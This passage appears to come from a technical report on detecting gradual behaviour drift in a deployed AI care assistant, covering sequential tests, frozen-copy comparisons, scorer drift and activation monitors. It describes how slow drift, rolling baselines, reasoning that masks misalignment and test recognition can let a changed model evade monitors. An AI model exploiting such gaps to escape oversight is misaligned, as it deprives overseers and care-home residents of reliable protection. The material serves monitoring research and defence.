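*Y*ₜ is the share of uncaring answers this week, and λ is the weight of the newest week in the plotted average. With 30 probes and a normal rate of 10%, the weekly share has a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation of the plotted average to 1.3 points. An alarm limit three standard deviations above normal would then be 13.8%.

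During the gradual decline, this average lags the true rate by about nine weeks, and its expected value crosses the limit in week 28. With λ at 0.3, the limit has to rise to 16.9% and the crossing moves to week 37. After a sudden fall to 80%, the larger weight is faster, taking about four weeks compared with five for the smaller. An operator who worries mainly about slow change should therefore give the newest week a small weight. These figures do not show that EWMA beats CUSUM, because they ignore random variation and the charts have different false-alarm rates.

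With either remedy, the manager should still expect 3.6 uncaring answers instead of 3 in week 10 of the decline, and 30 probes are too few for any chart to tell the difference reliably. The theory is also less helpful for slow declines than for sudden changes, because Shin and colleagues derive their limits on delay for behaviour that is stable after the change. An operator who fears a slow decline should therefore simulate one before choosing a threshold.

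### Testing by betting

The same sums can also be read as a bet, which makes it easier to drop some of the assumptions. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the assistant has become less caring. An uncaring answer doubles her money, and a caring answer multiplies it by 0.889. At the normal rate of 10% uncaring answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1. If the assistant has not changed, she cannot expect a profit, so large winnings are evidence that it has.

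An e-process is a running total of this kind. Formally, it is a non-negative quantity *E* whose expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the observer decides to stop, provided nothing has changed. Ville's inequality then limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

*P*(*E* ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the manager raises an alarm when $1 has become $20. She can check every week or after every answer, and her chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%, compared with 93% after a year of the repeated weekly test.

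But a single gambler is a poor monitor for a change that may come late. She gradually loses money while the assistant behaves normally, and after a year of this she has almost nothing left. If the assistant then fell to 80%, she would need about 1,290 probes, or 43 weeks, just to get back to the dollar she started with.

Shin and colleagues solve this with what they call an e-detector. A new gambler enters with a new dollar at every observation, so there is always one who started close to the change. The manager can follow the total wealth of all the gamblers, which is the Shiryaev–Roberts method, or the wealth of the richest, which is CUSUM on a different scale. If *L*ₜ is the multiplier for the latest answer, the two rules are

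Shiryaev–Roberts: *M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM: *M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × max(*M*ₜ₋₁, 1)

This controls false alarms because, in a fair game, the gamblers' expected total cannot exceed the money they brought in, which is $1 for each observation. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $1,560, they must on average have brought in at least $1,560, so the average run length is at least 1,560 observations.

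The total is always at least as large as the richest gambler's share, so at the same threshold Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts whenever the operator cannot work out a tighter threshold. In the care home, its true average run length is also much closer to the guaranteed minimum of 1,560 probes. One answer can at most double the total, so the true average lies between 1,560 and about 3,120 probes, compared with 56,000 for CUSUM.

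E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas shows that with a threshold of *b*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* observations is at most *t*/*b*. For the care home, this limit is under 8% for the first four weeks and 25% for the first quarter. Conversely, Ramdas proves that any alarm rule is equivalent to some e-detector if it satisfies a slightly more general form of this limit, which covers stopping times that depend on the data.

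Another advantage is that the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The manager could run three at once, with feared rates of 85%, 80% and 70%, and follow their mean, so she would not have to guess the size of the decline. In the worst case, one detector has to reach three times the threshold on its own, which takes about 25 extra probes after a fall to 80%. She cannot follow the highest of the three instead, because the guarantee does not generally hold for the maximum.

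### When the baseline is uncertain

The classical CUSUM needs the exact probability of every answer under normal conditions, but an e-detector can work with just an upper limit on the chance of an uncaring answer. In the care-home game, the gambler's average multiplier is at most 1 whenever that chance, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 10%. The guarantee therefore holds however the chance varies within that limit, for example from 4% one week to 9% the next.

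The method also works for scores on a scale, because it needs only their range and a limit on their mean. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that was doing badly in 2010–11. They assumed only that the point difference in a game was never more than 80 and that its average before any improvement was at most −1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team in 2014. A monthly care score between 0 and 10 can be monitored in the same way, except that the monitor should look for a fall.

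The operator often does not know even the normal mean. Comparing the live agent with the frozen copy on the same probe avoids this problem, and Richter and colleagues (2025) built a betting test for such pairs. Zhou and colleagues address the case where the operator has only one stream of data and a small sample from before the change, which they call a calibration set.

Before each new observation, their monitor also uses a model to compare earlier and more recent data, guess when something changed, and learn a score that separates the two periods. It then applies this score to the new observation and the calibration set. The gambler wins or loses depending on the difference between the new score and the calibration average. The model may use all the past data except the calibration set, since fitting the score to that set would make the comparison unfair.

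The guarantee on average run length is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the calibration set becomes very large. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 30 calibration observations were enough in the settings they tried, but ten were too few when the target average run length was 10,000 observations.

A care home should be careful about calibrating on only 30 answers. If the true rate of uncaring answers is 10%, about 18% of calibration sets of that size would contain at most one. A home whose set contained one would estimate the normal rate at 3%. If its monitor then bet directly on uncaring answers, with the stake that Zhou and colleagues used, an unchanged assistant would probably trigger an alarm within about ten weeks, even at a threshold of 1,560. The average run length can still be high, because other calibration sets produce very long runs. An operator with a frozen copy of the assistant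 has no reason to limit the calibration set to 30 answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three sources of real data:

- **Restaurant reviews.** They increased the share of reviews that mention a restaurant's ambiance from 52% to 88%. The fastest adaptive monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and it soon asked whether a review mentioned ambiance.
- **Photographs of birds.** They raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64% in one test, and with white crowns from 30% to 95% in another. A combination of two adaptive monitors was fastest in both.
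- **Notes from a clinical AI scribe.** The data were rheumatology notes that an AI drafted and clinicians corrected at the University of California, San Francisco. The supplier had updated the model in February 2026 without giving details. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones.

The scribe result is closest to the care home because it comes from a real update to a deployed product. The monitor also gave some idea of what had changed. On average, the questions about unneeded content applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Rheumatologists likewise reported less unnecessary information in the drafts.

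These tests don't establish whether the monitor can detect slow drift, because the changes were sudden and the three that Zhou and colleagues created themselves were large. A monitor that divides the past into "before" and "after" may have more trouble with a decline that has no clear beginning. It also needs an initial period without any change, which was 75 notes for the scribe, and a slow decline could begin before that period ends. For the version that uses a language model, Zhou and colleagues inferred control of false alarms from its design and from tests of the other versions rather than measuring it directly. That version also requires the language model to answer its questions in the same way throughout, so an unannounced update by the supplier could set off a false alarm.

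The monitor raised an alarm even though the update to the scribe was an improvement. A method that looks for any difference will also flag an assistant that has become kinder. In a care home, such a method would work best as a second chart beside one that counts only uncaring answers, because it could detect a change that nobody had thought to score.

### Answers that depend on one another

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's outputs form a process in which each step depends on earlier ones. The simplest statistical methods instead treat each answer as a separate draw from the same distribution. In deployment, prompts arrive in sequence, users adapt to earlier replies, tools return results that shape the next step, and suppliers update the model. Xie recommends that a monitor look for a change in how the model behaves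 given its history. The paper reports no experiment, but its description fits an agent with two years of memory well.

The fork removes one source of dependence, because the live agent keeps no memory of the probes. Probes run in sequence on the same fork can still affect each other within a round, so each probe should start from a fresh fork.

A problem that is harder to fix is that all the forks in a week share the same memory. If the live agent has just stored forty notes about a late delivery, those notes may affect all 30 answers. If the correlation between answers in the same week is only 0.1, the variance of the weekly result is 3.9 times what independent answers would give, and 30 probes carry about as much information as eight independent ones. A CUSUM that treats them as 30 independent answers will raise too many false alarms.

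| Guarantee | Assumption behind it | Effect of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 93% chance of a false alarm from weekly tests | Independent weeks | The true figure may be higher or lower |
| One false alarm a year from CUSUM with a threshold of 3.9 | Independent answers at a known rate | False alarms can come much more often |
| Run length of the adaptive monitor with a calibration set | Independent observations from the same source as the calibration set | The proof no longer applies |
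| Run length of an e-detector | A limit on the average, given the past | Holds as long as every week respects the limit |

The last row makes e-detectors appealing for this problem, but its condition must hold every week, not just on average. Suppose the assistant gives 5% uncaring answers in quiet weeks and 20% when its memory is full of deliveries, and averages 10% over the year. If the limit is set at 10%, an observer who knew about the deliveries could predict the bad weeks and bet on them, so the bet is no longer fair and false alarms may become too frequent. The operator would have to raise the limit to 20%, which makes a modest decline hard to see, or treat the bad weeks as a fault to correct.

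The operator can handle dependence within a week more easily, by placing one bet a week on the average of all 30 answers and setting the threshold in weeks instead of probes. The guarantee then holds however strongly the answers within a week are related, as long as the expected weekly average, given the previous weeks, stays within the limit. The monitor is somewhat slower because it can no longer react in the middle of a round.

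Comparing the live agent with the frozen copy does not remove the effect of the delivery notes, because only the live agent has them in memory. Null tests, which compare an unchanged agent with itself, measure the noise in a single round but not the ordinary variation between weeks. To measure that variation, the operator needs a trial period in which the live agent does its normal work and someone checks by other means that its care has not declined.

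### A baseline for an agent that is meant to learn

Choosing a baseline is a deeper difficulty, because the care home wants its assistant to change as it learns residents' names, habits and dislikes. Some of this learning will look like drift if the manager always compares the assistant with the copy from the day of approval, but a slow loss of care may never show if she instead compares it with its own recent behaviour.

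Helm and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation where five language-model agents asked each other questions and stored what they learned. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed over time, as the answer to a question about today's weather would. The chart tracked a summary of how the whole group answered. It raised repeated false alarms as the agents kept up with the changing answers if its control limits were fixed during an early period, but it stayed mostly within limits based on the latest 200 steps.

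They then made one agent gradually replace its answers with a fixed, useless phrase. When the transition took ten steps, the updating chart detected it clearly. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the behaviour and the chart mostly missed it, although the other agents' accuracy declined slowly and did not recover. Helm and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that deliberately changes slowly enough can stay within such limits.

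A rolling baseline can hide a gradual decline like the care home's because the baseline falls too. Suppose the manager compares each week's score with the average of the previous eight weeks. That average lags about four and a half weeks behind, so if the score falls by 0.2 points a week, the expected difference is 0.9 points, whether the decline has lasted one year or five. With a fixed baseline, the difference would reach 10 points by week 50.

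A better statistic does not solve this problem. CUSUM can add up small differences, but with an updating baseline those differences stop growing. The chart designed for a fall to 80% needs a difference of more than 4.5 points before its sum tends to rise. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM detects the decline but also adds up changes from wanted learning.

Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved in general, that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and also detect every harmful change. Their proofs for updating charts assume independent observations from a stable distribution, and their own simulation does not meet that assumption. Their agents were simple, answering questions from a database with one prompt. The conflict still seems hard to avoid, because an improvement and a decline can produce the same amount of change in the data. A statistical rule cannot separate the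 two unless someone has specified which changes are wanted.

The simulation had questions with permanent answers and questions with changing ones, and people in a care home could divide many of a battery's scenarios the same way. Recording a refused pill as taken or ignoring a sudden weakness in one hand is wrong whatever the agent learns about the residents. For these scenarios, the manager can keep the original frozen copy as a fixed baseline and treat any lasting decline in the agent's performance as a fault. How close to sit or when to wake someone depends on the resident, so in those scenarios the frozen copy needs the same information about the resident as the deployed agent for the comparison to be fair.

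The baseline for the second group may still need to change occasionally. Each change should be a recorded decision, made after nurses and relatives have looked at actual answers from both versions, and not an automatic weekly update. The original copy should stay in use beside the new one, because ten approved updates that each let through a one-point loss would lower the assistant's score by ten points, and only the comparison with the original would show the whole loss.

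## Controlled experiments with a known change and a frozen copy

A frozen copy is a fair standard only if it answers the probes under the same conditions as the live agent. If a home probes the copy only once, on the day of approval, later differences from that score may come from a new server, a stricter scorer or harder scenarios rather than from the agent. If both versions answer the same probes in the same session, most of these changes affect both scores and cancel out when the operator subtracts one from the other.

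Suppose a score is the sum of how caring the version is (*c*₁ for the live agent, *c*₀ for the frozen copy), how easy the probe is (*d*) and how favourable the scorer and server are that day (*s*). The difference is then

(*c*₁ + *d* + *s*) − (*c*₀ + *d* + *s*) = *c*₁ − *c*₀

In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because a probe may be harder for one version than for the other. Each version's randomness also remains in the result.

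In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran the same unmodified model on several rented servers, and its share of acceptable answers varied by up to about 3 percentage points. Some of this may have come from the scoring, since one gap of 2.8 points shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan left out replies that took no position. Still, an assistant declining by 0.2 points a week would take 15 weeks to lose 3 points.

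### What to freeze

According to Xie, drift can enter a deployed system through the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the feedback loop with users or the policy on refusals. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same.

| Part | What the operator stores | Change that could pass for drift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model file itself | The supplier updates the model under the same name |
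| Memory | All notes as they stood on the approval date | The frozen copy keeps notes from earlier probes |
| Instructions | The full text, including rules on refusing and on calling a nurse | A manager adds a rule against lifting residents |
| Tools | A simulated version of each tool with fixed replies | The call-bell system returns a new error message |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the wording is) and maximum reply length | Someone raises the temperature |
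| Reasoning settings | Whether the model reasons before it answers, and for how long | Someone shortens the reasoning to save money |

The frozen copy keeps its old weights and memory. The other four parts have to be identical for both versions within a session and should stay the same from month to month. If a rule changes, the operator gives the new rule to both versions and records the date.

*ProbeID* (2026) tracked external tools for eleven weeks by comparing their answers with those they gave when first admitted. One tool returned a different error message after a reinstall. The method depends on a trustworthy reference, because if a tool was already compromised when admitted, later checks will accept the compromised behaviour. Similarly, a frozen copy preserves any faults the assistant had when the home approved it.

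An operator can also test whether a change comes from the weights or the memory by running the original weights with today's memory, and today's weights with the original memory. If the stored notes are the cause, their amount may matter as well as their content. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs the same 25 probes after a real working session and after filler. A care home could likewise give another frozen copy thousands of harmless notes and see whether it also becomes less attentive.

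### Decline or legitimate learning

A difference between the two versions shows that something changed, but not whether the change was bad. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes a simple measure, the probability that two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request:

*D* = Pr[*g*₀(*x*) ≠ *g*₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose. In the care home, the outcomes might be going to the room, calling a nurse or waiting until morning. When the value is above zero, *RADE* treats the changed cases as ones to inspect, since an update may improve the outcome. The measure also misses changes within an outcome, such as when an assistant still goes to the room but no longer asks about the resident's numb hand.

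Some changes make a model better in one way and worse in another. *Machine Psychometrics* gives the example of a model that becomes warmer but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. A nurse would have to read both versions' answers to judge such a case.

A control copy that has also been trained can help separate the effect of particular training content from the effect of training in general. Kaplan's main experiment trained one copy of a model on good advice and other copies on mixtures of good and harmful advice. After training on good advice alone, one model's refusal rate for harmful requests was 19 points lower than before any training, and another's was 31 points lower. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory, but they show why he measured the effect of harmful advice against the copy trained on good advice. If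 he had used the untouched model, he would have blamed the harmful advice for changes that any training might cause.

The care home could do something similar if its assistant learns by retraining on its logs. The operator would retrain two duplicates of the original copy, one on the full log and one on a log with the suspect material replaced by ordinary entries. A difference between the two would suggest that the suspect material was the cause, while a decline in caring behaviour in both would suggest that the training itself is harmful.

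### A betting test for two versions

Once both versions answer in pairs, the operator needs a rule for when to stop and raise an alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed one in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They know of no earlier use of sequential testing to detect changes in a model's behaviour. The test requires only the versions' answers and a function that scores each answer between 0 and 1.

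The null hypothesis is that the behaviour has changed by no more than a chosen tolerance, ε:

*H*₀: 𝒟(*P*₀, *P*₁) ≤ ε

*P*₀ and *P*₁ are the distributions of scores for the original and current versions, and 𝒟 is a distance between them. With ε at zero, any change in the distribution counts. The gambler's money is then multiplied after each prompt by

*S* = [1 + φ(*b*₀) − φ(*b*₁)] / e^ε

where *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the two versions' scores. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the versions. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the multiplier can't become negative.

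Richter and colleagues define the distance 𝒟 as the largest average gap between φ(*b*₀) and φ(*b*₁) that any permitted network could produce. When 𝒟 is within the tolerance, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε. The gambler cannot expect a profit, so her money forms an e-process, and an alarm at $20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

To test the method, they removed the safety training from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on unsafe answers. They saved ten corrupted checkpoints of each model during this training. Each version then continued prompts from a standard collection, and an automatic service scored the text for toxicity (rude or hateful language). For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs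 of up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect the more distant checkpoints.

False alarms stayed below 5% when each original model was compared with itself using different random seeds. Richter and colleagues also compared each of the ten Llama checkpoints with itself in 24 runs. One checkpoint had two false alarms, a rate of 8%, and the others had none. The total of two in 240 runs is well within the promised limit.

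They also trained Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five models became more toxic. The largest shift came from training on describing code, spotting stereotypes and altering sentences, and was larger than in a model deliberately trained to refuse less. Learning to order supplies might likewise affect how an assistant treats residents, so probes should not be limited to the skills it has been practising.

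A tolerance set too high can hide a real change. Richter and colleagues once set it to the amount that adding worked examples to the prompt changed a model's translations. For a small model, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test flagged a better translation model within about 100 prompts in nearly every run. For a larger model, the examples changed the translations much more, so the tolerance rose to 0.0604. The test then detected no difference from another translation model, even though that model's average score was about 55% higher. If a care home set its tolerance by how much a new instruction changes the assistant, the test might likewise miss a real loss of care.

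### The test applied to care

A simple version for the care home scores each answer as caring or uncaring, with φ fixed at 0.2 for a caring answer and −0.2 for an uncaring one, and no tolerance. Suppose the frozen copy is still caring on 90% of probes and the live agent has fallen to 80%:

| Frozen copy | Live agent | Share of probes | Money multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | Caring | 78% | 1 |
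| Caring | Uncaring | 12% | 1.4 |
| Uncaring | Caring | 2% | 0.6 |
| Uncaring | Uncaring | 8% | 1 |

The gambler's money changes only on probes where the two versions differ. Its logarithm grows by an average of 0.12 × ln 1.4 + 0.02 × ln 0.6 = 0.030 per probe. To turn $1 into $20, the logarithm must grow by ln 20, or 3.0, so she reaches the alarm after about 99 probes, or a little over three weeks at 30 probes a week.

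If the live agent has not changed, it and the frozen copy are equally likely to be the only one that gives a caring answer, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. This holds whether their shared rate of caring answers is 90% or 60%. The operator therefore doesn't have to estimate that rate, as they would for an ordinary CUSUM chart.

Using the same probes for both versions speeds up detection. If the two versions' answers were unrelated, as they would be on separately drawn probes, only the frozen copy would give a caring answer in 18% of pairs, and only the live agent in 8%. The difference would still be 10 points, but the alarm would take about 152 pairs to go off, because more of the disagreements would be due to chance.

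A tolerance slows the test down. In this example, allowing a loss of 5 points (ε = 0.02) raises the expected wait from 99 probes to about 295.

Small declines in caring are much harder to detect. Suppose the live agent has lost only 2 points, with only the frozen copy caring on 7% of probes and only the live agent caring on 5%. With multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6, the gambler would tend to lose money, because her bets are too large for so small an advantage. The best multipliers would be about 1.17 and 0.83, and even with these, detection would take about 1,790 probes, or 60 weeks. The neural network can learn how much to bet, but learning this uses up data.

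Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, because general prompts may never reveal them. An assistant that ignores a single familiar bell would be such a case. Running a separate test for each type of scenario makes a local change easier to find, but each test then needs a higher threshold. With four tests and an overall false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold would be $80 instead of $20, and the wait in the example would be about 145 probes on the affected type.

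### Measuring how small a change is detectable

Kaplan's October 2026 study measures the probes' precision more thoroughly. He tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can work through a problem in writing before replying, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. One battery covered self-interest (whether the model declines resources or access its task doesn't need), and another covered acceptance of human oversight. These two batteries each had 180 probes, made from 30 scenarios worded six ways. A third battery consisted of 35 harmful requests.

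To create a change of known size, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted the replies into categories such as accepting an extra resource, declining it or hedging. Kaplan measured drift as the difference in the share of aligned replies between a model trained partly on harmful answers and one trained only on correct answers.

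He began with a null test, in which each of 40 configurations answered all the probes twice. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, although nothing had changed. The differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) applies the same principle, counting a difference as drift only when it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one configuration.

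The null test shows how often a design finds something that isn't there. The minimum detectable drift describes what it is likely to miss. For a detection probability of 80% and a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The smallest detectable change on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers varied more. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many scenarios, so a design that can detect a change of 8 points with 30 scenarios would need 120 to detect a change of 4.

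In log-odds, a fall from 95% to 92% is the same weakening as a fall from 63% to about 51%. A test of Llama would probably detect that 12-point fall, so the sensitivity is similar and the 3-point figure does not mean that easy scenarios are better. Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model starts away from both ends of the scale.

At a loss of 0.2 points a week, a drop of 8 points takes 40 weeks, so a care home that ran a single comparison of this size after six months and found nothing could not conclude much. A sequential test can do better by combining rounds. Kaplan therefore reports each negative result with a bound on the change that could have gone undetected. In one comparison of Qwen with reasoning off, for example, he detected no drift but could say only that any drift was probably smaller than 9.2 points.

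Kaplan also separated the sources of noise. The models' randomness caused 73 to 96% of the variation in individual self-interest comparisons, and the scorer only 2 to 16%. Rescoring 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time. He concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. Running the same questions more often helps only up to a point, because repetition averages out the model's randomness but not the real differences between scenarios. In some comparisons, the similarity of answers to paraphrases tripled the variance, so 180 replies carried about as much information as 60 independent ones.

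Kaplan measured only how consistently the scorer labels the same reply, so this may not contradict Itkin's finding that a better score for each observation mattered more than a better way of adding scores up. A scorer that always misses one type of neglect adds no noise, but a better scorer could reveal a change that asking more questions would not.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's central finding is that the same fine-tuned Qwen models gave very different results with reasoning on than with it off. The table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

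| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, the model with reasoning on was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights had drifted by 30.4 points. The model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

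A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the model showed 21 points of drift without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some drift, but much less, and the evidence for this was weaker. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then concealed it, since misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies.

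One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training influence the answer again. Reasoning also moves every version's score towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, but Kaplan notes that this could not account for 30 points. Training on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but he has not done this.

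The care home's monthly round should use the same reasoning setting that the assistant uses at work. If the assistant reasons at length about care plans but answers call bells at once, the probes need both settings. Even if the assistant always reasons, a second set of results with reasoning off is also worth having, because it may reveal a change before a shorter time limit or a cost-saving update makes it appear in the assistant's work. This second set does not measure how the residents are being treated now.

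The operator also has to decide how long the model may reason and what happens when it doesn't finish. Kaplan's fine-tuned models often used up their limit of 8,000 tokens without answering. This happened at least once on 30% of probes for the model trained on correct advice, and on 40% for the one trained on harmful advice. In the main experiments he discarded these attempts and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points appeared at the 75% dose. Retrying may therefore discard some of the most informative replies.

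Kaplan also tested the effect of memory by placing 100 medical exchanges before each probe, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the answers itself. Its self-interest score differed by at most a point between the condition where all the answers were harmful and the one where all were correct. This suggests that a record of past misconduct does not necessarily change behaviour, but he ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden drift elsewhere. A hundred exchanges is also much less material than two years of notes.

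The contrast between the two reasoning settings is too large for noise or server differences to explain, but it is unclear how far it generalises. The study has a single author, tested two small models, and used only one training run for most doses. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, in one step, whereas an agent in a care home would change over months of experience. All the probes were chat questions, and none of the batteries measured care. Chua and colleagues, whose work Kaplan discusses, found harmful answers in a larger model with reasoning on, but they trained only on all-correct and all-harmful data, so it is unknown how much drift reasoning would hide in that model.

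He did find that drift can be concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. In a preliminary run, the average over seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points, too little to detect statistically, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. This supports charting each dimension of care separately.

### Scorer errors that cancel and errors that don't

An AI scorer may be less capable than the agent it judges. Kaplan argues that this matters less for detecting drift than for judging whether an agent is good. If the scorer has the same biases before and after a change, those biases cancel out when the scores are compared.

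The argument works for a constant amount added to every score. It works less well for a scorer that misses some failures. If the scorer recognises a share *r* of uncaring answers and wrongly marks a share *f* of caring ones as uncaring, then

measured change = (*r* − *f*) × true change

In Kaplan's check of medical answers, for example, the scorer labelled none of the correct reference answers as harmful but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. At that rate, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7. The null test cannot reveal this error, because when there is no true change, the scorer would still correctly show none.

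Kaplan acknowledges that the comparison fails if the scorer cannot detect any of the change, or if no probe touches the behaviour that changed. It also fails if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, and his AI judges rated his probes as very test-like. Drift that changes how the answers sound can also bias the comparison. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a judge without written criteria rated hollow replies higher on average than the originals. If the live agent drifted towards platitudes, such a judge would score it higher, and the bias would not cancel because the frozen copy would not share the new style.

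A scorer can also change during the year. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of answers with human marks and has the current scorer mark them again at regular intervals. Drift in the assistant cannot affect these stored answers, so if the gap between the scorer's marks and the human marks changes, the scorer must have changed. The method correctly attributed the drift to the scorer in all 60 runs in which one Gemini model replaced another as scorer, and in 110 of 120 runs in which Li made the scorer's instructions stricter. A common alternative, which runs an ordinary significance test on a rolling window after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

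Scoring both versions in the same session removes much of this problem, but not all. If a new scorer caught 50% of uncaring answers where the old one caught 80%, a true difference of 10 points would shrink on the chart from 8 points to 5, and the assistant would appear to have improved. Li's check would show that the scorer had changed, but it has to run often enough to do so before the main chart misleads the manager.

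Measures that need no judgement offer another check. *ContextEcho* supplements its AI judge with six measurable features of each reply and a test of whether the agent still follows a simple format rule. The care home could record how many questions the assistant asks, how long it takes to respond and how often it calls a nurse.

### How a rolling reference absorbs drift

All these comparisons use a fixed reference. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) uses a simulation to show what can happen when the reference moves with the agent. A simulated agent chose among six tools for 300 steps. From step 50, the share of safe tools among its choices fell gradually from 75% to 15%, and it shifted mostly to tools of moderate risk. It never used a forbidden tool, so a monitor that checked only for broken rules raised no alarm.

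Fernandez compared two scores. The first measured the distance between the agent's recent choices and its own accumulating history. It rose to 0.388 at step 261 but fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour. By then the history contained so much drifted behaviour that the latest choices looked less unusual. The second score used a reference frozen after the first 50 steps. It kept rising, passed its alarm level of 0.20 at step 256 and ended at 0.217.

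The important result is that the rolling score fell while the drift continued. It was higher than the frozen score, but the two are on different scales, so this does not mean that it was more sensitive. Fernandez says the rolling score would fall almost to zero over a long period, but does not show this. The comparison comes from one author and a single random seed, with simulated tool choices and no language model. The frozen score started at about 0.15, partly because it includes the average risk of the tools even when nothing has changed, so its rise was modest. The mechanism agrees with the simulation by Helm and colleagues, in which an updating chart mostly missed a slow failure.

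A rolling reference is still useful alongside a frozen one. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on quantum encryption equipment, uses both. As the equipment ages, it drifts harmlessly from the frozen reference, which makes attacks harder to distinguish. The rolling reference cancels most of this drift, so abrupt attacks show clearly. It can miss an attack that develops more slowly than its window moves, but the frozen reference eventually detects it. In a care home, a rolling chart could flag a sudden change after an update, while the comparison with the original copy would still be used to detect slow decline.

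### Readings from inside the model

An operator who can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can also look for drift there. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to character traits. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes these "persona vectors" as directions that seem to control a model's persona, such as an "evil" one.

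Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned this idea into a monitor. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model with instructions that expressed a trait and with others that contradicted it. If **h**⁺ and **h**⁻ are the average activations in the two cases, the trait's direction is

**d** = (**h**⁺ − **h**⁻) / ‖**h**⁺ − **h**⁻‖

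They did this for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and then kept the directions fixed. At each later checkpoint, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted on other training runs then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

On 468 checkpoints from datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it had raised the alarm by the time behaviour crossed the danger threshold. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight check for deciding when to run fuller behavioural tests. They also found that harmless training can shift the readings substantially, and that the monitor may need recalibrating for a new model or training method.

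Kaplan used their code on his own models. At the 75% dose, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its full shift, in line with its behaviour when reasoning was off. But training on correct advice had already moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. Two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. A changed reading is therefore a reason to investigate, and it needs to be compared with the reading from a copy trained on harmless data.

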